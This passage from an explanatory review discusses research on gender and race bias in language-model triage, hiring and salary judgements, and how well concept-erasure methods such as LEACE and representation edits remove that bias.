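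One measure can improve while the other barely changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audited five language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, and measured how often changing the patient's gender changed the judgement (the flip rate). One remedy was to remove the patient's name, age and gender from the prompt. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this moved the ratio of changes in one direction to changes in the other from 2.15 to 1.00, but the flip rate only fell from 12.0% to 11.9%. For Gemini-3-Flash, the flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%.

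This remedy edits the text rather than the representation, so it isn't erasure. It also shows why a flip rate needs a baseline. If removing those details had made the two prompts identical, any remaining flips would have come from randomness in the model's answers. Sending the same prompt twice would show how often that randomness causes flips.

### Tests of hiring bias since 2025

No 2026 study appears to have repeated Karvonen and Marks's edit, but several have tested the bias it is meant to correct. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when scoring Japanese résumés. Telling the models to disregard gender did not help, but leaving out the name removed nearly all of the bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited fourteen models from GPT-3.5 onwards and found that the direction of bias had reversed between generations.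 The one model that favoured white-sounding names also favoured men's names.

Which gender a model favors can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions. On average, every model estimated 1.0% to 2.8% more for the male versions. Part of this gap came from wording the researchers added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. But when both versions had the same wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter.

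Salary estimates would therefore be a useful second test for an edited model. An edit that removes gender should shrink both the model's preference for interviewing women and the salary gap in favour of men. An edit that only makes the model less favourable to women would shrink the interview preference but widen the salary gap.

A model's decisions can also have equal averages for men and women while becoming less like those of a model that doesn't know the applicant's gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked two models not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them. These instructions mostly reduced the average bias, but they moved the answers further from those the models gave when the prompt actually omitted race and gender. The same comparison would work for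 an edited model, and might have revealed Gemma-3 12B's added leniency.

### Does erasure need an "absent" value?

Toker and colleagues argue that erasure is ill-defined for attributes such as gender because they are never absent. In their LIBERTy benchmark, they used LEACE to estimate a concept's effect by subtracting the prediction for the erased representation from the prediction for the original. They did this only for medical symptoms, because a patient may not have a headache, whereas everyone in their other datasets is either male or female.

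LEACE is as well defined for gender as it is for headaches, because its formula doesn't treat either value as the absence of the other. It moves each vector by *k*(*x* − *μ*)*δ*, where *δ* is the difference between the group means. Swapping the labels for men and women reverses the sign of both *k* and *δ*, so the edit stays the same. If 30% of patients have headaches, LEACE moves the means of both groups to the overall mean, which is 30% of the way from "no headache" to "headache", rather than to "no headache".

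The objection applies more strongly to measuring gender's effect by subtracting the erased prediction from the original. Suppose a model gives a man a 0.7 chance of an interview, his female counterpart 0.5, and the erased version of either 0.6. For the man, the subtraction gives 0.1, but the effect of changing his gender is 0.2. With more than two values, as with race, one erased prediction can't give a separate effect for each possible change. Comparing the outputs for the two erased inputs in a pair avoids this problem because it doesn't require a genderless original.

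LEACE was also inaccurate in LIBERTy on the symptoms, even though they have an absent value. Its average error was 0.65, where zero is perfect, compared with 0.36 for the best matching method. It ranked the effects of two changes correctly 46% of the time, compared with 75% for the best matching method.

Erasing gender still leaves a choice of where to put the erased vectors. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the component along the race and gender directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from the values the model normally encounters along those directions.

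Changing the gender in a representation, rather than erasing it, avoids the need for a neutral position. Simai and colleagues converted BERT vectors of biographies to a chosen gender and passed them to classifiers trained beforehand. The gender classifier identified the chosen gender 99.9% of the time, and the profession classifier was right for 78.2% of biographies. Matching only the group means gave the same profession accuracy and a slightly larger gap between men's and women's true positive rates (0.109 compared with 0.105). Matching the covariances too lowered profession accuracy to 74.0% and widened the gap to 0.154, so the classifier treated the groups less equally even though their vectors were statistically more alike.
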